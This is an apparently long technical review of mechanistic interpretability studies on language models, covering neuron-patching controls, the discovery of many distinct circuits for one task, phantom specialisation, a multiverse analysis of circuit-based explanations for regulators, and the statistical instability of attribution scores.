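Replacing activations with values from comparable inputs is a *content-matched control*. It keeps each neuron within its normal range and changes only what could be specific to the question. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-2 small with averages rather than zeros.

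### How much of the shift is about Simba

In the Lion King demonstration, the model's switch to a particular related name is weaker evidence against this objection than it seems. When the small models failed a two-hop question without any intervention, they typically answered with the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. An intervention that only disrupts the second step could therefore produce "Simba" even if the affected neurons carry no information about him.

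Yavuz tested this by patching the same 12 neurons with their values from a different two-hop question. On the Lion King question, for instance, the neurons might receive their values from the Eiffel Tower question. The table shows the typical fall in the margin as a percentage of its starting value, so a fall of more than 100% is a flip.

| Question and source of the activations | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
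|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, values from its own first step | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Same question, values from a different two-hop question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Different question, values from that question's own first step | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Values with no connection to Simba had roughly half the effect of the matching ones. That was nearly enough to flip a typical answer, so much of the shift comes from disruption. The matching values also seem to push the answer towards the bridge, since patching them in raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7.

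Yavuz also selected a separate group of 12 neurons for each chain, based on the effect of zeroing them. Compared with patching, zeroing these groups lowered the correct answer's logit more (by 5.4) and raised the bridge's logit less (by 2.7 across the three models, and by only 0.5 in Qwen). Asked where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, Qwen answered "France" after zeroing, which is neither the correct answer (Italy) nor the bridge (Leonardo). Zeroing did make Qwen answer "Simba" to the Lion King question, so it can produce the same change as patching.

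In the transfer tests (last row of the table), the neurons chosen for one chain had little effect on the others, unlike the group from the capital-city study. They did transfer to other phrasings of their own question, with a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 between the old and new rankings of the subsets. The patched groups are therefore specific to their chains, but the second row is a reason not to conclude that they simply encode the bridge.

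### Reporting a group of neurons

Yavuz recommends that anyone who presents a group of neurons as the cause of an answer report three things:

- the result of a content-matched control as well as a random one
- the sizes of the subsets that are sufficient
- the answer margin before the intervention

The first would have revealed the capital-city group. The second would show whether "these 18 neurons" could have been "these four", and the third would show how easily the answer could change. Disjoint alternatives belong on the list too, because a distribution of sizes does not show whether the small subsets share the same few neurons.

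The study is small and has a single author. It tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on 10 or 11 chains each, and its claims about necessity and uniqueness apply only within the 12 preselected neurons. Each question had just one random control group, and the interventions did not touch earlier positions in the prompt, where a model may have already worked out the bridge. The calculations for the two-hop questions also used low-precision numbers, and repeat measurements had errors of up to half a logit, which matters for chains whose margin was barely above 1.

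Other work is mixed on whether such small subsets would be enough in a larger model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps when a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changed the output by steering those neurons. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that models recall facts through several paths, which would make a single essential group less likely.

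Larger models also seem to use more neurons at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to the Goodfire essay, studied a 35-billion-parameter model in which small groups of neurons called experts handle each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These counts do not predict how many of Goodfire's 18 neurons are necessary, because keeping a model's predictions intact is a different task from flipping one answer. Testing every combination of those 18 neurons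 would mean measuring 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets, 64 times as many as Yavuz measured for each question, on a model too large for Yavuz's hardware.

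## Different circuits for the same task

Yavuz could test every subset of a group of 12 neurons, but had to choose the group first. In a small enough network, an analyst can test every possible circuit and every account of what each one computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation.

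Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search that started from circuits, researchers ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose "on" and "off" values match the neuron's high and low activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average.

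In the other search, the researchers started from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they patched the neurons' activations from one input into a run on another and checked whether the network's output equaled the algorithm's output after the same swap. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, at a total of 159 locations in the network.

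More than one explanation therefore passed at each of four levels:

- several circuits reproduced the network's answers
- a single circuit had several readings
- several algorithms passed the swap test
- a single algorithm passed it at several locations

Another network that Méloux and colleagues trained on XOR has a circuit that can be read in two ways. One of its neurons has its lowest activation when exactly one input is on, a higher one when both are off, and its highest when both are on. If the analyst counts the two higher levels as "on", the neuron detects equal inputs, and the output neuron inverts its result. If only the highest level counts as "on", the neuron detects that both inputs are on, and the output neuron copies the answer from a different neuron. Both readings fit all the activations, but they differ on where the network computes XOR.

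The counts also include less interesting differences. Two gates count as separate readings even if they differ only on a combination of values that never occurs. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do not affect the answer.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the counts can't simply be extrapolated to them.

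### A search that avoids circuits already found

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues changed the search so that each new circuit would differ from those already found. Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections at the level of detail they used.

The search gives each connection e an adjustable number lₑ. A function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance that the connection stays in the circuit. The search then adjusts all these numbers to minimise the loss

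L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap(R)

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers from the circuit. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The λs set the weight of each penalty, R is the set of connections in the earlier circuit, and the other two terms are

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ) over all connections E

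L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ) over the connections in R

These sums have the same form, so the penalty for keeping a connection is proportional to λₛ if the connection is new and to λₛ + λₒ if it was in the earlier circuit. The search can still reuse a connection if it helps enough to outweigh the extra penalty. The model's weights never change, and every connection outside the circuit carries zero. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that works under these conditions a *sheaf*.

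For indirect object identification, the search found circuit A, with 1,158 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both gave the right name in every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%, although Chen and colleagues call the 4.1% overlap close to chance. Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

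The overlap was much higher for the circuits' components (64.2%) than for their connections. A and B therefore use many of the same attention heads and MLP layers but connect them differently.

The researchers then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and together used 7,382 connections, nearly a quarter of the total. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core. However, those 11 connections alone were enough to identify the right name in over 90% of sentences, which is hard to reconcile with 20 unrelated mechanisms.

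### A circuit with three connections

Three of these 11 connections form a chain that reached 86.7% accuracy by itself. The chain runs from the input words to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers.

The wiring suggests how a head that normally works against the correct answer could still produce it in this chain. The chain supplies the head with the information it copies but not the information it uses to decide where to attend, so the head should attend to every word equally. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower John's score more than Mary's, because John appears twice and Mary once, and the chain will answer "Mary".

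Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Since removing one connection already breaks the chain, the drop after removing a second must involve other routes that use the same connections.

So no single connection is indispensable, but a circuit seems to need at least one of the three. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of them, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of sentences. It did find accurate circuits after they separated the sentences by the order of the names.

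Separating the two groups may have made the task easier. The correct answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit can succeed by using position alone, without detecting which name appears twice. Running each circuit on the other group would show whether the circuits rely on position.

### Does the intact model use these circuits?

A circuit's accuracy measures what the selected connections can do when the others are set to zero. A search over 32,500 connections might find a solution that the intact model never uses. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, since the right name only has to score slightly higher than the wrong one, whereas the full model scores it several logits higher on average.

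Removing A or B partly tests whether they are independent mechanisms that both work in the intact model. If they were, B should still be able to do the task without A. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections and almost all the rest of the model in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Removing B has nearly the same effect.

The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, in which case A and B are not independent. Or B may work only when the rest of the model is switched off, in which case it doesn't describe how the intact model works. The test is imperfect because the completeness term rewards the search for including connections whose removal does damage, whether or not they normally help produce the answer.

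Chen and colleagues also tried a different search method, Edge Pruning, with two targets. When the circuits only had to do the task, the lowest overlap between any two was 6.4%. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, it rose to 34%. The researchers attribute the increase to connections that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Another possibility is that the stricter target excludes solutions the model does not use.

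The findings extend beyond one task and model. The penalised search found pairs of accurate circuits on eight other sets of prompts, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%. In Pythia-160M, the number of connections shared by 20 circuits also fell to a few dozen, though these circuits solved only about 80% of the name sentences.

Running the same search on GPT-2 with random weights would be a more direct control. If that search also found small, accurate circuits, finding them in the trained model would be weak evidence about how the trained model does the task.

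### The mathematical argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also argue that circuits with little overlap should be common. If each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, a circuit's effect is the sum of what its connections add. There can be so many circuits that some must have nearly the same sum.

Choosing 10 connections out of 20 gives 184,756 possible circuits. If each circuit's result consists of two scores, each rounded to one of 100 values, there are only 10,000 possible results, so at least 19 circuits must share the same result.

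In the general version, a circuit has s of the model's E connections, no connection changes any score by more than B, and scores are rounded to the nearest multiple of δ. Two circuits are guaranteed to produce the same rounded scores if

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

The left side is the number of possible circuits. The right side is an upper limit on the number of possible results, where D is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. If enough circuits produce the same result, a further counting argument shows that two of them overlap very little. If both also keep every score within half the answer margin of the full model's score, they give the same answers as the model, by the same reasoning as the 2e condition for route margins.

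The proof assumes that the connections' contributions add up and leaves out the normalisation steps. That is a doubtful approximation for circuits that discard over 95% of the connections, especially in a model where some heads compensate for the loss of others. The proof also assumes that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's. This assumption is crucial because the counting argument shows only that the two circuits agree, and both could still be wrong.

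The guarantee also weakens as the test set grows. The proof treats GPT-2 small as having 12 × 13 = 156 removable parts, which allows at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The right side of the inequality is at least 2ᴰ, so the condition cannot hold once D, the number of scores to match, reaches 156, as it would with one score for each of 156 prompts. The experiments divide the model into more connections, which raises this limit. The argument makes it plausible that many circuits have similar effects, but it does not prove that a particular model has several accurate ones.

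### Phantom specialisation

Bayat Makou and colleagues, including one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 study, reached a very different conclusion about the task of copying a repeated sequence. They searched for circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

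The circuits seemed to be specialised by frequency. Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words in all but the smallest model. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference in overlap was small. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Repeating the search on new sequences from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

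The circuits also worked nearly as well on the other bands. In the four larger models, accuracy averaged 2 or 3 percentage points lower than on the band used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function *phantom specialisation*.

The size of the shared core depends on how strictly one defines it. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections found in all five recovered between 14% and 71%, and recovered less as the models got larger. If circuits can use interchangeable connections, few connections will appear in every circuit, even when most circuits have a lot in common. Chen and colleagues counted only connections found in all 20 of their circuits, so they may have underestimated the shared core.

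Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested a band's own connections by adding them to the strict core. They divided the average gain in accuracy on the other bands by the gain on the original band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the original band

In Pythia-1.4b, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70m. These figures may overstate how well connections specific to one band transfer, because the added connections may include those shared by several bands. That would explain why, in all five models, the gain on the original band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, to within rounding. This problem does not affect the accuracy of the whole circuits on other bands.

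For further evidence, the researchers replaced each model's running sum at the last word with its value from a different sequence. The four larger models then gave that sequence's answer at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of sequences from the same band and pairs from different bands.

Some circuits transferred better than others. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, transfer remained high, but rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

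### A control with two known mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their tests on ten small transformers trained to switch between two rules depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a memorised table.

Seven of the models learned both rules. Six of these passed the ablation check, meaning that removing the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, while removing the MLPs impaired the memorised rule but not copying.

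Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule but 57.7% accurate on the other. The transfer efficiency was −6%, so the connections specific to one rule slightly harmed performance on the other. The procedure can clearly detect a difference this large, where the two rules used entirely different types of component. The control does not show that it would detect two subtly different ways of using the same heads.

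A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. This raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and 85 in Pythia-1.4b, compared with keeping only the selected connections. An incomplete circuit can look almost perfect because the test restores connections the circuit lacks. This kind of test would also make Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B look much more alike, since they share most of their components.

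### One task with several mechanisms

Other tasks give stronger evidence of distinct mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses 32 variants of four tasks, which differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. The paper finds a circuit for each variant and tests it on related variants, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the estimated noise.

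| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means keeping track of which object is in which container, for example to complete "The coin is in box A and the ring is in box B; box A contains the". In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

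The total of 43 out of 136 pairs should not be read as a general rate, because the results vary too much between tasks and about three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding. All nine pairs from sequence completion, which is a form of copying, transferred both ways, which agrees with what Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Only 3 of the 21 pairs from indirect object identification transferred both ways. Different circuits may therefore be versions of one mechanism when the task is copying, but reflect several mechanisms when the task is choosing a name.

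Some of the one-way transfers may resemble those of the rare-word circuits in Pythia-1.4b, where the larger circuit may have contained the parts that the smaller one relied on. Overlap alone would have been a poor guide to which circuits transferred. The median overlap was 45% for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, and 55% for those that transferred one way.

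A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms without losing accuracy. The researchers mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. This combined circuit recovered 92% of the model's behaviour on addition and 70% on entity binding, at least as much as the circuits found on each task separately. Those separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, with scores of −17% and 12%. Of the combined circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high score on a varied dataset therefore does not guarantee that a circuit represents one mechanism.

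The researchers proposed grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. This separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, it did not consistently separate the circuits better than random grouping did.

### Circuits for individual prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer's score. For each attention head, it looks for the information from earlier components that caused the head to attend to a particular word. It removes the most important pieces until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold, then traces those pieces back to the components that produced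 them. The model runs normally throughout, so the method does not rely on a circuit working when everything else is set to zero.

The circuits for indirect object identification formed clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same attention head could receive different information in different clusters, and Franco and colleagues conclude that the models have different mechanisms for identifying the right name. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many components but often passed different information between them.

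Comparing circuits can therefore mislead in either direction, since circuits with the same components may also compute different things. The GPT-2 clusters make it more plausible that the circuits Chen and colleagues found for each name order reflect real differences in the model. Those circuits might still be shortcuts that work only because the answer is always in the same position.

### Telling rival circuits from equivalent ones

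The overlap between two circuits means little without a baseline, so an analyst should first repeat the search several times on the same kind of data. If the circuits differ as much between these repeats as between two conditions, the structural difference between conditions is not evidence of separate mechanisms. Analysts can also test what the circuits do in several ways.

| Test | Expected result for one mechanism | Expected result for two mechanisms |
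|---|---|---|
| Run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other | Both remain accurate | At least one fails |
| Remove each circuit from the full model | Similar damage on both sets of inputs | Damage mainly on the circuit's own inputs |
| Exchange internal states between the two sets of inputs | The model gives the answer that belongs to the inserted state | The model often gives some other answer |
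| Try inputs on which the two proposed rules disagree | The circuits give the same answers, including the same mistakes | The circuits give different answers |

The transfer test should keep only the selected connections. Transfer may fail in both directions just because the search missed a few connections the circuits needed. Repeating the search helps rule this out.

Transfer tests can't distinguish mechanisms that work on the same inputs. Circuits A and B both solved all the test sentences, so exchanging those sentences between them would not show whether their mechanisms differ.

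Sentences for which two rules predict different names could distinguish the rules. For example, if the three-connection chain lowers a name's score each time the name appears, it should fail when the correct name appears most often. In "Mary and John took Mary's car to Mary's house; John gave a drink to", Mary appears three times and John twice, so the chain should score "John" higher, while a model that tracks who is giving the drink should still score "Mary" higher. Running the chain, circuits A and B, and the full model on such sentences would show which of the circuits follow the same rule as the model.

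## One circuit analysis repeated under thousands of settings

Even for the same model and task, analysts looking for a circuit must choose how to score connections, what to replace the removed ones with, and how well the resulting circuit must perform. Published studies differ on all three, often for good reasons. Some psychologists responded to a similar problem in data processing with *multiverse analysis*, in which they run every defensible combination of choices and report the full range of results. A conclusion that holds across nearly all combinations does not depend much on which choices the analyst made.

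*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a multiverse analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale fixed the plan and pass marks in a timestamped public repository in August 2026, before the main run, and took every analysis option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective from which the search scores connections | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
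| How to alter the input that supplies replacement values | 4 |
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for selecting the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sentences | 5 |

A *specification* is one complete combination of settings. Two of the ablation methods never use an altered input, so the choices of ablation method and altered input combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways, for a total of 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the seven objectives crashed because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error, since the library was part of what the study was testing, and continued with the other 15,840 specifications.

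Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit. For the other 8,279, or 52%, no circuit met the threshold. Comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage from removing a circuit, had a failure rate of 0.3%, while the other three metrics had rates between 63% and 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the results instead of the intended 25%.

### From a circuit to a statement

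The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale wrote a program that uses fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of this kind. In the main version, the statement gives the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale avoided using a language model to write them because variation in the model's output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

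The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different statements. If n_c of the N specifications give statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The *modal share* is the share of specifications that give the most common statement. Suppose five of ten specifications give "early layers, distributed", three give "late layers, sparse" and two give "middle layers, sparse". The modal share is then 50%. Of the 45 pairs of specifications, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and the other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, about 69%.

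In the actual study, the flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", with a share of 41.1%, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28.5%. Mahale points out that these two statements contradict each other about where the same model performs the same task.

Part of that contradiction comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, while over a quarter had 10,000. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, evidently "early layers, distributed". The statement "late layers, sparse" describes small circuits by definition. An analyst who keeps the 10 most important connections is asking a different question from one who keeps 10,000, and both answers could be right.

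### What standardising the settings achieves

A regulator could respond by requiring everyone to use the same setting. Mahale estimated the effect by comparing only specifications that shared that setting.

| Setting held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered input | 70.9% |
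| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric reduces disagreement most, but the statements still differ for most pairs. A regulator might reduce disagreement more than the table suggests by fixing two settings together. In a separate analysis, Mahale attributed 79% of the variation in circuit size to the combination of ablation method and altered input. The table fixes these one at a time, so it does not show how much disagreement would remain if both were fixed.

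Circuit size has a much larger effect than any single setting. When the statement names only the layers and not the size class, the flip rate falls to 57.3%. When the comparison is also limited to circuits with the same number of connections, it falls to 27.1%. The threshold rule determined circuit size in this study, but a regulator could require a fixed number of connections.

The 27.1% figure averages two very different groups. Mahale breaks down the results by size for statements that include the size class, where the average is 27.5%. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed with others of the same size. For smaller circuits, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%, or about 45% when those sizes are pooled. Requiring all circuits to be the same size would therefore leave a lot of disagreement unless that size were about a sixth of the model's 32,491 connections or more.

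Mahale also compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes. The random circuits had a lower flip rate overall, 67.7%, but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP layer, so it always produces the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The search therefore does find something about the model, at least in small circuits, but between 500 and 2,000 connections, discovered circuits still gave conflicting statements more often than random ones.

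### Do the circuits compute the same thing?

The circuits shared few connections. The median pair overlapped by 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. Some of this is due to differences in circuit size, since a circuit of 10 connections can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes.

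Bayat Makou and colleagues, who described phantom specialisation, think that a search draws at random from a large set of equivalent circuits. Low overlap between two circuits, even of equal size, would then be weak evidence that their computations differ. If they are right, many of the flips in Mahale's study may be switches between different descriptions of the same computation.

Mahale's reply is that equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Raw agreement is a poor test of this, because two accurate circuits will agree on most sentences anyway. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

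κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa measures how much two circuits agree beyond what chance would produce. If each circuit is right on 90% of sentences and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Agreement of 82% would then give a kappa of 0, and 91% would give 0.5. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.015, so knowing where one circuit failed gave almost no information about where another would fail. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

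That conclusion is too strong. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing if "right" means scoring the correct name above the other one, as is usual for this task. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero even if they share a mechanism. Poor accuracy doesn't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But for accurate circuits, kappa depends mainly on the few sentences they get wrong. Two imperfect copies of one mechanism could fail on different sentences and still work the same way on all the others.

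The copying task gives another reason for caution. Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different frequency bands but near zero for circuits from the same band. By Mahale's standard, repeated searches on the same kind of input would have found unrelated mechanisms. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the data from another search in the same band, its accuracy changed by less than 2%.

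Oddly, circuits from the same band agree less than circuits from different bands, possibly because each repeat used newly generated sequences and the comparison may have matched verdicts on different examples. Kappa would then be near zero even for identical circuits. Mahale reused the same agreement measures with a random seed that selects the sentences, but the paper does not explain how it matched sentences between seeds.

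The two studies also differ in most other respects:

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing the right name | Copying a repeated sequence |
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Search | Fast methods based on gradients | ACDC, which tests connections one at a time |
| What varied | The analyst's settings | How common the words were, and the sample |
| Circuit accuracy | 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's, in the four larger models |
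| Main test | Success on the same sentences | Success on one another's inputs, and exchange of internal states |

Some of the disagreement in the multiverse study could come from weak search methods. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, a gradient-based method from the same family as those Mahale used. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered at most 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC recovered at least 79%.

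Each view may be right about the circuits it is based on, because copying may have one mechanism while choosing a name has several. Researchers could test this by running accurate circuits of equal size from the multiverse study on the same set of sentences, including some for which the proposed mechanisms would produce different names.

### A rule for filing an explanation

Mahale proposes that a provider should file a circuit-based statement only if enough specifications support it:

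modal share ≥ 1 − α

The tolerance α is the maximum permitted share of specifications that give a different statement. The provider would list the defensible options with a citation for each, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report the modal share, the flip rate and the number of discarded specifications. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct.

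Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance. The modal share of 41.1% fails at all three, since even the 20% tolerance requires a share of 80%. Simpler statements did better but also failed. The simplest version, written for people affected by a decision, allowed two possible statements and had a modal share of 72.9% and a flip rate of 39.5%.

Passing would be a fairly weak guarantee. If 80% of specifications give one statement and 20% give another, the statement passes at the loosest tolerance, yet two analysts choosing specifications at random would disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. That exceeds the 20% flip rate Mahale had chosen as the limit for stability. Because a statement can pass with a flip rate of 32%, the 27.1% flip rate among circuits of equal size does not by itself show that such statements would fail.

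The rule also lets the provider draw up the list of options, so a provider could leave out options that give conflicting results or add several that are nearly identical. Requiring citations limits this but does not prevent it. Every specification that yields a circuit counts equally, whether that circuit is right 51% or 95% of the time. A high modal share could also reflect a bias common to the methods.

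The evidence for the rule comes from one author, who tested one model on one task and lost more than half of the specifications. The options all came from a single software library, so other defensible choices might add to the disagreement. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, including what would count as a refutation, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

### Why the scores vary

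Some of the disagreement arises before an analyst selects any circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a connection's importance as its average effect over all of a task's inputs, which analysts have to estimate from a sample. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the effects exactly by patching one connection on one input at a time. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

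Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the analyst estimates them from 100 inputs. If the standard deviation is half the average and the errors are independent, the weaker connection will have the higher estimate about 23% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the average, this rises to about 36%. An analyst who can keep only one of the two will therefore often keep the weaker one.

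To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers redrew a dataset 100 times by sampling the original inputs with replacement, a method called *bootstrapping*. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. The researchers tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, so many of them were poor explanations as well as unstable.

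More data would reduce this kind of noise but would not help choose between circuits that fit equally well, like those Méloux and colleagues enumerated in tiny networks. The paper therefore does not treat instability as proof that a task has several valid circuits.

Better scoring can also help. Wu and colleagues traced some of the noise to how EAP-IG scores connections. This method applies integrated gradients, multiplying the average gradient along a path of inputs by the total change in a connection's activation. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step along the path by the change in activation at that step.

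For example, suppose connection A adds y² to the output, where y is its activation, and y rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and then stays at 1. A's true contribution is 1. The gradient, 2y, averages 1 during the rise and equals 2 afterwards, so EAP-IG gives A a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. CEAP ignores the gradient once the activation stops changing and gives the correct score of 1. If connection B's activation also goes from 0 to 1 and B adds 1.5 times that activation to the output, both methods score B at 1.5, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks A above B. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such separate contributions correctly.

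Wu and colleagues then drew four samples of 1,000 sentences for each of three tasks and compared the circuits from each sample. In four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP did not remove the differences between circuits for different sentence templates, which they attribute to the models themselves.

The measure of a circuit's quality can also be unstable. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect by the full model's, and the ideal ratio is 1. If the model's effect on one sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the effects differ by only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found sentences where the ratio was off by 20 or more, mostly because the full model's effect was close to zero. An analyst who compared circuits on single sentences could therefore reject a good one.

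Even the way an analysis handles ties can change its result. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC, which most researchers treat as free of randomness, produced substantially different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, but far less when ties were broken at random.
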